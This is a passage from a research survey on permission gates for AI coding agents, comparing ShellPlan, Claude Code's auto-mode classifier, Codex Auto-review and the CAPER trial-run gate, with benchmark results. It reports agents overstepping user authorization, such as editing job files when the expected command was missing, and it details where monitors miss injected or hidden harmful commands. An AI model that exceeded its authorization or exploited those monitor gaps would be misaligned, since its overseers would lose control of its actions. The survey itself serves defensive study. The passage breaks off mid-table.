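An early version of Codex had rules of this kind. In OpenAI's *execpolicy-legacy*, the rule for the copying program `cp` permits only the option for copying folders, in any of three spellings. It requires one or more files to read and exactly one file to write. When the checker cannot determine whether a command is safe, it returns "unverified" and the user decides.

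A command can fit the rule for `cp` and still write to the wrong place. The checker therefore returns "match" instead of "safe" and gives the role of each argument. The calling software must then determine where the paths lead. The checker also supplies the standard locations of `cp`, so the software does not run whichever `cp` comes first in PATH.

OpenAI had to keep extending the rule language to cover more of the commands it wanted to permit. In November 2025, it relabeled the system "legacy" in favor of the prefix rules Codex now uses, which are simpler to write but do not describe the arguments after the prefix.

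safe-chains' *How It Works* describes an open-source checker that plugs into coding agents and still works at the level of options. It approves `git log` but not `git push`, and lets a text-processing program print an edited version of a file but not change the file itself. When one program starts another, safe-chains extracts the inner command and checks that too. Commands it does not recognize go to the agent's normal permission check. According to safe-chains' *Security*, the tool does not prevent approved commands from reading private files, whose contents would then reach the company that runs the model.

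Claude Code also has a built-in set of read-only commands, and for some of them it checks the options too. Anthropic explains that Claude Code asks for approval if it cannot fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks when an unquoted wildcard appears with a program that has options for writing files, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that looks like such an option.

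With both safe-chains and Claude Code, a shell reads the line again after the check, so the two readings can still differ.

### How ShellPlan works

Li designed ShellPlan to remove the second reading. It compiles the text once into a plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs itself if the plan passes.

A plan is a tree of simple commands joined by four operators. These run two commands in order, run the second only if the first succeeds, run the second only if the first fails, or connect the two with a pipe. Each simple command has the form

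*c* = ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩

where *A* contains variable assignments, the *w*s are words and *R* contains redirections. The first word must be literal text, so the plan always identifies the program. The other words may include variables, wildcards and nested commands, which become smaller plans inside the larger one. Plans have no loops or functions, and the compiler also rejects some everyday features, such as the `~` that stands for the home directory.

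ShellPlan then compares each command with its specifications. These cover 20 programs, mostly for viewing or searching files, and include six Git subcommands that normally only read. A specification lists the permitted options, the values they take and how many other arguments may follow. The command may set variables only for language, time zone and display. A read-only policy lets the command redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.

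Git needs an additional check because a repository's settings can make it start other programs. Before any Git command, ShellPlan reads the settings of every repository in the workspace and escalates if any setting is not on a list of harmless ones. It also forbids other commands in the same pipe from writing files while Git runs, since they could change the settings after the check.

When a plan passes, ShellPlan fills in the variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again. It confirms that each program's file is outside the workspace, because an attacker could have planted a substitute inside it. It then starts each program directly through `execve`, with the arguments it has just checked.

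### One search written two ways

Suppose an agent wants to see where a Python project defines its functions. It might propose this command, which searches the `src` folder for "def" and prints the first ten matching lines:

```
grep -rn 'def' src | head
```

The compiler produces two simple commands joined by a pipe, and both programs have specifications. ShellPlan reads `-rn` as two options, one for searching subfolders and one for printing line numbers. It treats `'def'` as the text to find and `src` as the place to look. Neither command sets a variable or redirects output to a file. ShellPlan therefore admits the plan, finds the two programs outside the workspace, and starts them with a pipe between them.

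The agent could also move into the folder before searching, as in one of Li's examples:

```
cd src && grep -rn 'def' .
```

This command is just as harmless, but ShellPlan escalates it. `cd` changes the folder in which later commands run, and the compiler does not track that folder, so it can't determine what the final dot refers to. If the agent receives the reason for the refusal, it can rewrite the search in the first form.

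Claude Code accepts `cd` into a folder inside the workspace if the rest of the line is also read-only. It makes an exception for Git, because running Git in a different folder can trigger that folder's hooks. Li suggests adding similar tracking to ShellPlan.

### What the theorems guarantee

Li's first theorem covers how ShellPlan interprets a command. If ShellPlan escalates a line, it has run none of the line's commands and opened none of the files named in its redirections. At most, it has run a few fixed probes, such as those that read Git's settings. If it admits the line, every process it starts directly is either one of these probes or a command from the plan that passed the checks, and it passes no part of the text to a shell.

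ShellPlan can still interpret a Bash command incorrectly, but it runs the same interpretation that the gate examined. A mistake can therefore give the agent a wrong result, but it can't cause an unexamined command to run. Such mistakes seem to be rare. Li ran 343 admitted commands from recorded agent sessions through both ShellPlan and Bash, and the outputs matched exactly every time. Among 434 admitted commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands, one produced a different result because a nested command did not receive its input.

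The second theorem limits the effects of an admitted plan if every program in it has a specification. The only processes that run are the plan's own commands, the probes, and helpers that trusted settings call for. The only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from sorting, and Git's index, apart from anything those helpers write.

This result depends on the assumptions that inherited environment variables, settings outside the workspace and installed programs are trustworthy, and that each program behaves as its specification describes. The first assumption would fail if, for example, an earlier command had altered a settings file in the home directory.

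Li tested parts of the second assumption. A scan of 1,213 options found no mismatches between a program and its specification over whether an option takes the next word as its value, although an earlier scan had found nine. Li also ran Git 765 times with settings from the list of harmless ones, and Git never started an unexpected program.

Mistakes in the implementation are another risk. Two rounds of auditing found 33 faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan, 14 of which affected security. In the third round, none of the 21 active attacks succeeded against the final version under the read-only policy. That round also found a gap in how ShellPlan protects repository data under a looser policy that lets commands write to the workspace. The proofs make the design more convincing, but implementing it correctly took several attempts, even for a gate that covers 20 programs.

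The second theorem also limits only processes and files, not network traffic, which is an important omission for a policy about external side effects. The read-only policy escalates download tools because they are not on its list of permitted programs, but the theorem does not prove that the permitted programs never open a connection.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

Under the read-only policy, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases that Li used to test the eight agents' checkers. Among the ordinary commands, it escalated 12 of the 161 that only read (7.5 percent) and wrongly allowed none of the other 316. Mistral Vibe and Codex, the strictest existing checkers, each escalated more than twice as many read-only commands. Li designed both ShellPlan and these tests, so its advantage over the other checkers may be smaller on commands that someone else selects.

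Li also measured how the gate affects complete agents. Ten language models each attempted 19 tasks under four conditions: no gate, Roo Code's gate, a language model as judge, and ShellPlan. Nine tasks contained an attack, six were standard development tasks, and four were designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Escalated commands failed because no person was available to approve them, and the agent had to try something else within a limited number of turns.

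| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 0 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 2.1 ms |
| Language model | 6 | 50 | 37 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 1.3 ms |

ShellPlan was the only gate that stopped every attack, but with 90 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends to about 4 percent. In a second benchmark of 250 runs with disguised attacks, none got past ShellPlan, while 146 succeeded without a gate.

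Running only commands with a complete specification reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 93 to 74 of 100. The next table shows this drop separately for the six frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3, and the four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

| Models and tasks | Completed without a gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, standard (36) | 36 | 36 |
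| Frontier, unsupported syntax (24) | 24 | 20 |
| Smaller, standard (24) | 17 | 13 |
| Smaller, unsupported syntax (16) | 16 | 5 |

The smaller models account for 15 of the 19 lost tasks. The tasks designed to cause trouble also account for 15, and 11 are in both groups. On standard tasks, the total fell by only four, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125).

The models differed in how well they recovered from a refusal. ShellPlan escalated the first command in all 40 attempts at the unsupported-syntax tasks, and the agents finished 25 of them by rewriting the command or using another tool. Frontier models usually found another way, so the strict grammar added some turns but caused few failed tasks. If a user runs a small model on a laptop, ShellPlan could make the agent much less useful unless someone is there to approve escalated commands.

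### Coverage in recorded sessions

Because benchmark prompts may not reflect how agents normally write commands, Li also tested ShellPlan on the 60 recorded sessions from real software projects, using a test plan fixed in advance. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2 percent), slightly more than Codex's checker. In the other 12 sessions, recorded with an agent called OpenHands, ShellPlan admitted none of the 108 read-only steps. It escalated every command because OpenHands began each one by changing to the project's folder.

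The same gate can therefore approve three-quarters of one agent's read-only steps and none of another's because of one difference in how they write commands. `cd` caused 130 of the 221 escalations of read-only steps across both sets. Another 68 came from `nl`, a program that prints a file with line numbers and has no specification. If ShellPlan supported both, its coverage could rise from 61 percent to at most 96 percent, since some of these commands may contain other features it does not support.

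Even if the policy covered every read-only step, many commands would still need review. The 60 sessions contained 1,457 shell commands, and ShellPlan admitted 348, or about 24 percent. Many of the others changed files or started programs that the policy does not list, so escalating them was correct under a read-only policy. A developer who wants an agent to work unattended needs another way to handle those commands.

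Only five of the 348 commands that ShellPlan admitted broke the policy as written. All five did so because Git refreshed its index, an exception that the theorem allows for.

In one test of 20 ordinary changes to workspace files, ShellPlan permitted only 2 under one policy that lets commands write to the workspace and 4 under another. It can check the targets of the shell's own redirections, but it has no specifications for most programs that modify files directly. An agent would have to make the blocked changes with a separate editing tool.

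### Test runners and interpreters

A specification describes how a program responds to its options, but the effects of a test runner such as pytest depend mostly on the test files it runs. A test file could delete a folder or upload data even if the specification listed every option correctly. ShellPlan escalates interpreters such as Python and the shell, along with programs that run any command passed to them as an argument. Users can permit pytest, Make or npm in their own policies, but the second theorem does not apply to plans that include them.

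When Li permitted pytest in the SWE-bench sessions, ShellPlan admitted 398 commands, of which 44 (11 percent) changed files or started programs in ways the policy prohibited. All 44 were pytest runs. Codex's and Roo Code's checkers, which match only the beginning of a command, had almost the same error rate under this policy, at 12 percent (46 of 390 admitted commands and 48 of 402, respectively).

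Most of these effects may have been harmless by-products of testing, since the sessions were ordinary attempts to fix bugs, but a gate can't confirm this from the command. Agents need to run tests to check their work, so users have a strong reason to allow tests and contain their effects by some means other than the specification.

A gate also controls only the commands that pass through it. When Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, ShellPlan blocked all five attacks that had worked against Codex's own gate. But Codex itself started a program named in the repository's settings before the model's first turn.

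### How agents respond to strict policies

The operating system, like a gate, can refuse a command. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions enforced by the operating system, so the policy applied to a command's effects rather than its text. The agents attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times at each of three levels of access. The first level gave them full administrative rights, the second removed those rights, and the third also made most of the disk read-only and limited network access to a list of approved sites.

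All 12 agents had lower success rates under the strictest policy, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, while its cost rose by only 21 percent.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required an action that the policy prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5 percent without restrictions, 66.9 percent without administrative rights and 65.1 percent under the strictest policy. About three-quarters of the average loss came from removing administrative rights. Limiting the network and the disk as well had a fairly small effect on average, though there were large differences between tasks.

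The agents rarely gave up when an action failed. Early stops increased only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. Nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of programming tools from source code after the usual installation failed. On one task, the agent succeeded as often as before, but the median run cost 2.9 times as much.

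This persistence helps an agent finish a legitimate task after an unnecessary refusal, as the frontier models did with ShellPlan. But an agent pursuing a prohibited goal is also likely to try several routes, so a command gate that misses some of them may only delay the effect. The agents in this study saw the restrictions as ordinary error messages, and nobody told them that a policy was in force. A gate that explains its refusals might reduce the wasted effort.

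Losses were also predictable. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's official solution under the strictest policy before looking at how the agents performed. Agents' success fell by 2 points on the 50 tasks where this solution still worked, compared with 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. A team could similarly run its routine scripts under a proposed policy to find out which work the policy would disrupt.

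### Replacing the shell

A developer can also avoid having to read shell text by giving the agent a substitute for a real shell. just-bash, a program from the web-hosting company Vercel, imitates Bash and its common utilities in TypeScript. Commands work on virtual files, and in the command-line version, changes stay in memory and disappear afterward. Python and JavaScript are off by default, and the download tool `curl` does not exist until the developer configures network access.

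Because just-bash reimplements each command, its developers determine what the command can do. But this prevents an agent from running arbitrary programs installed on the machine, including many compilers and project tools. just-bash is also beta software and runs without virtual machine isolation, so a fault in its code could expose the real system.

Structured tools, such as "send message" or "read file", remove the shell language altogether. Jing's gate accepts structured requests alongside shell commands, and it doesn't need to parse shell syntax for the structured ones. But the two parts of the software that prepared requests once interpreted a field differently, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on how it arrived. Structured requests still need an exact, shared definition of every argument.

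*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents lose without a shell by testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of office work. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, agents with only Bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only structured tools. In APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, they scored 4.8 to 7.4 points higher. Agents with Bash also used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process.

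The choice of tools may explain part of the gap. TheAgentCompany had no suitable catalog, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools, and a better catalog might have narrowed the difference. The shell also has the more general advantage of letting an agent combine many actions in one call. More than 94 percent of calls by the Bash-only agents combined commands or used other features beyond a single plain command. In APEX-Agents, the median call was 12 lines long, and many calls contained whole programs for an interpreter to run. ShellPlan would escalate those calls.

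Mak and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the agent writes a short program that can act only by calling the approved tools. This used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but its scores were mostly similar and always below those with Bash. They recommend Bash where an organization can isolate what the agent runs, and the restricted programs where its rules require a fixed catalog of tools. Their experiments measured performance and cost but not how often either arrangement prevented harm.

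## People and language models as reviewers

ShellPlan left about three-quarters of the commands in the recorded sessions undecided. When a gate's rules return "ask", the agent usually waits for a person to approve or refuse the command. If nobody is there to answer, the software may refuse it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally does this when another program runs it without an interactive session. Claude Code and Codex can also refer undecided commands to a second language model.

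### Approval by a person

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that a reviewer has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. People are well placed to judge the fit because they set the task, but the prompt often gives them little help in judging what the operation will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on a single line. If that command starts a script, the user is approving code that the prompt doesn't show.

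*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. A few reports involved both.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Its August update puts the figure at 97 percent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But an approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people read, because most commands should be approved. If an agent asks for 1,000 approvals, 10 of them for harmful commands, a careful reviewer might refuse those 10 and another 60 that were harmless but unwanted. A reviewer who refuses 70 at random would also approve 93 percent, but would let through about 9 of the 10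 harmful commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read some requests closely. This comparison is loose, however, because people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic also measured attention directly in a coding study. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

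This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it may overstate the problem because the testers were not risking their own code or data. The decline over a session may also be partly due to people who click quickly, since they see more prompts and so make up more of the later responses.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate should treat human attention as a limited resource. It compares two hypothetical gates, one that asks a person for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second provides more oversight but may have the worse outcome, because by the three-hundredth request the tired reviewer approves everything. If this is right, a gate's two kinds of error are connected, because each needless escalation makes the reviewer slightly more likely to miss a harmful command later.

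In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Developers who had heard of incidents involving agents had about 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

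Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow interpreters such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python".

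### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier's decisions. Read-only actions skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because users can review them later through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, unless a narrow allow rule covers them.

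The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the full text of each command. The software removes everything else the agent wrote and all tool output. Anthropic withholds the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It withholds tool output because prompt injections usually arrive that way. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address and the agent follows it, the classifier receives the command to send the file but not the page, and nothing in the user's request explains the command.

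When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't determine from its limited input whether the agent looked up the name or guessed it. Still, the classifier did worse on the overreach tests when Anthropic included the withheld material. A version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

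A model reviewer can take the user's request into account, whereas a rule about `git push` applies the same way whether or not the user wanted a push. A model also has some information about many programs, so nobody has to write an entry for each one.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action's real effect and to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. A fast filter first answers yes or no, erring toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model receives the same input again and is told to reason before deciding. The table shows how Anthropic tested this two-step process.

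| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning can only reverse the filter's blocks, so it reduces false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

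In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but incorrectly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the history on the server.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

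### Later results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The classifier is better than an inattentive person at recognizing obvious danger, but Anthropic does not report its false alarm rate for this experiment.

Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Differences in the kind of work people do in each mode could explain part of this gap.

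Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the state σ, such as whether a repository is public or has uncommitted changes. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average when Claude ran with permission checks bypassed.

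OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, it reviewed 720 and refused 7, and only 3 of those refusals led Codex to stop and ask the user. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3 percent of prompt-injection cases in three main categories.

Auto-review also approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer, and they do not expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

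### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. In 128 prompts, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it could cover and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorized, and each environment also contained similar items the agent was supposed to leave alone.

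The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0 percent). Many of the 115 never reached the classifier, which did not review the 93 actions that edited project files. When the agent could not find the expected command-line program, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9 percent).

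These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17 and 0.4 percent, but they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic measured misses on actions someone had already recognized as wrong, and false alarms on everyday work, most of which is probably easy to judge. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and they warn against comparing the rates directly or applying theirs to ordinary use. Their cases are also especially hard for a classifier that receives no tool output, because the agent often learns who owns a job or branch from that output.

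When the stakes were higher, auto mode blocked a larger share of both unauthorized and authorized actions. Its miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, and the share of authorized actions it blocked rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8 percent of tasks in auto mode and 29.7 percent with permission checks bypassed.

The study used one model and ran each prompt once. Another language model labeled the actions, and a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and changed its default model, so the current version may perform differently.

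### Static rules with a model for unclear cases

CARE uses a model much less often. On the main test, its static rules decided all but 23 of the 549 commands. Consulting the model halved the false alarms by letting three harmless file transfers through, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance. The detection rate did not change.

When the same model judged every command alone, it caught 67.3 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with CARE's 75.9 percent, and blocked 11.2 percent of the harmless ones. When Liu and colleagues changed CARE's settings so that the model decided 88 commands instead of 23, detection fell to 70.0 percent and false alarms did not decrease. Good rules were more reliable than the model's judgment, at least for this fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

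The model did more damage in a test of 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B had itself written in response to harmful requests. Without a gate, 74.8 percent of the commands ran successfully in a sandbox. The static rules lowered this to 37.3 percent, but letting the model decide the unclear cases raised it to 52.5 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was too lenient because it was judging commands like those it would write itself. The model also did not see the user's request, which Anthropic's classifier relies on.

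CARE rarely interfered with harmless work. An agent completed 57.0 percent of 300 ordinary tasks with CARE, compared with 57.3 percent without a gate and 50.0 percent when the model judged every command.

### Delay and cost

CARE's static rules take about a third of a millisecond per command. Consulting the model for unclear cases raises the average to 2.3 milliseconds on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Reviewers that use larger models are slower. Wu and colleagues tested one based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Its median decision took 3.3 seconds, one in 20 took more than 11 seconds, and it cost $0.017 per task.

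Review by a language model may still save time overall, even if it adds a few seconds per command, because an agent can wait much longer for a person. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier's tokens.

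### Code the reviewer has not read

A model may have information about every standard program but none about a script in the user's project. Anthropic's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text appears in the agent's actions. If the script was already in the project, its contents normally reach the agent only as tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive.

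Wu and colleagues built the YoloFS-Ext benchmark to test this weakness. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With no approval step, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 62.7 percent did, and the classifier blocked 3.9 percent of the safe twins. The comparison is rough because the two agents ran in different software and the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's model.

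A more suspicious reviewer tends to block more safe tasks. When Wu and colleagues' own model reviewer received only the command, it let 44.1 percent of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 52.0 percent of their safe twins. Giving it the whole conversation lowered harm to 17.6 percent but raised false blocks to 61.8 percent. When the model also predicted the command's effects from the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but false blocks stayed at 61.8 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute these false blocks to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves.

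Reviewers have the same difficulty with code from outside the project. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in an August 2026 blog post that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he could not see how any version of it would catch harm inside a malicious third-party package. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the reviewer reliably separated dangerous tools from harmless ones only when it received a record of what the command had done in a trial run.

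## Judging a command by a trial run

In a trial run, the gate executes the command in a restorable copy of the environment, examines the effects, and then keeps or discards them. The reviewer can therefore observe what the command does in the current state σ instead of estimating Eff(*s*, σ) from the text *s*.

### From snapshot to verdict

Wu and colleagues built a gate of this kind, called CAPER, for agents that work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. CAPER handles each proposed command in five steps:

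1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network turned off, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short list of effects.
4. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads this list together with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and returns "allow" or "block".
5. If the verdict is "allow", CAPER keeps the container as the command left it and gives the agent the output. If the verdict is "block", it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

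CAPER runs a permitted command only once and keeps the result the reviewer judged. For everything inside the container, this removes the gap between checking a command and running it.

The third step is needed because the raw record is long and mostly routine. CAPER first measures what the shell and the tracer do on their own and subtracts that from the record. It then keeps lasting file changes, reads of credential files, attempted network connections, and output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. When a process prints or sends something, CAPER also lists the files that process had already read, since the message may include their contents.

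SABER's dependency-checking script secretly reads a credentials file. CAPER reduced the record of the script's trial run from 165 kilobytes to a 3.4-kilobyte list, which showed that the script had read the file, printed 165 bytes and repeatedly tried to reach outside addresses. The reviewer blocked the command because checking dependencies requires none of these actions.

Other systems save the earlier state differently. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Try, a tool that runs a command over an overlay, a layer that stores changed files and leaves the originals alone. The user can then inspect the changes and decide whether to apply them. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, also proposes the reverse, in which a command changes the real files while the system saves the old versions.

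A snapshot is of little use unless something judges the command's effects. The gate in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before any command it classifies as uncertain, but restores the snapshot only if the command reports an error. This cleans up after a failed installation, but doesn't undo the damage from a script that deletes the source code and finishes without an error.

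### Results on SABER and the paired tasks

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. The first was SABER, which Hu and colleagues built from earlier benchmarks, vulnerability reports and ordinary development work. Wu and colleagues used the 682 of its 716 tasks that need only a shell. In 275 of these, someone has planted instructions in the project or in a tool's output. In 174, the request is reasonable but the agent may choose a dangerous way to carry it out. In the other 233, something in the project shows that the request itself is dangerous.

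The second was YoloFS-Ext, which pairs each of its 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code. Wu and colleagues made it from 13 small projects and packaged the harmful code in four ways: as a script, behind a Makefile, behind a longer chain of scripts, and as a compiled program.

The evaluation compared CAPER with six existing systems: CARE, Claude Code's auto mode, the staging system YoloFS, and three language models trained to recognize unsafe requests or actions. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash throughout, and each system attempted each task once. All figures in the table are percentages.

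| System | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | Dangerous paired tasks: harm | Dangerous paired tasks: safely completed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
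| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

On SABER, 6.7 percent of tasks ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent with the six other systems. The best of the six was auto mode, whose 95 percent confidence interval of 12.2 to 18.0 percent lies above CAPER's 5.0 to 9.1 percent. On the dangerous paired tasks, the harm rate was 7.8 percent with CAPER and 35.3 to 94.1 percent with the other systems. CAPER blocked only one of the 102 twins.

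The fairest comparison is between the two Claude Code rows. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER and kept the same agent and reviewer models. Harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the paired tasks.

The figure for twins understates how often CAPER interfered, because it counts only blocks of the command that starts the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 paired tasks, so it interrupted at least five of the twins. On SABER, it blocked 24 percent of commands and stopped the agent at least once in 79 percent of tasks. Those tasks have no harmless twins, so nobody can tell how many of these blocks were mistaken. Compared with running without approval, CAPER lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4 to 48.6 percent and raised the share in which the agent declined or paused before doing harm from 9.1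 to 19.1 percent.

The SABER scores depend partly on software that reads command text, and that software made some of the same mistakes as command gates. For example, it counted a search for the letters "scp" as a use of the file-transfer program `scp`. Wu and colleagues corrected such errors for every system. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0 percent and the other systems' rates were 16.0 to 23.4 percent, so CAPER's lead does not depend on the corrections.

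CAPER's advantage also varied with the kind of harm. The rate of information leaks fell from 27.2 percent without approval to 4.3 percent with CAPER. CARE's static rules did slightly better than CAPER on file destruction, with a rate of 8.5 percent compared with 10.6 percent. The rate of outbound network harm fell from 9.6 percent without approval to 5.8 percent with CAPER, a difference of about two tasks. The paired tasks include no network harm, since every harmful tool deletes or overwrites a file in the project. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about local effects than about network effects.

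The choice of agent affected the harm rate more than the choice of gate did. With no approval step, DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, caused harm in 52.7 percent of the SABER tasks, 33 percentage points more than GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues compared prediction with observation by giving the same reviewer either the predicted effects described above or the record from a trial run. GPT-5.6 Luna followed references between files up to three levels deep to make each prediction.

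| The reviewer receives | Harm | All twins blocked | Script twins blocked | Compiled twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
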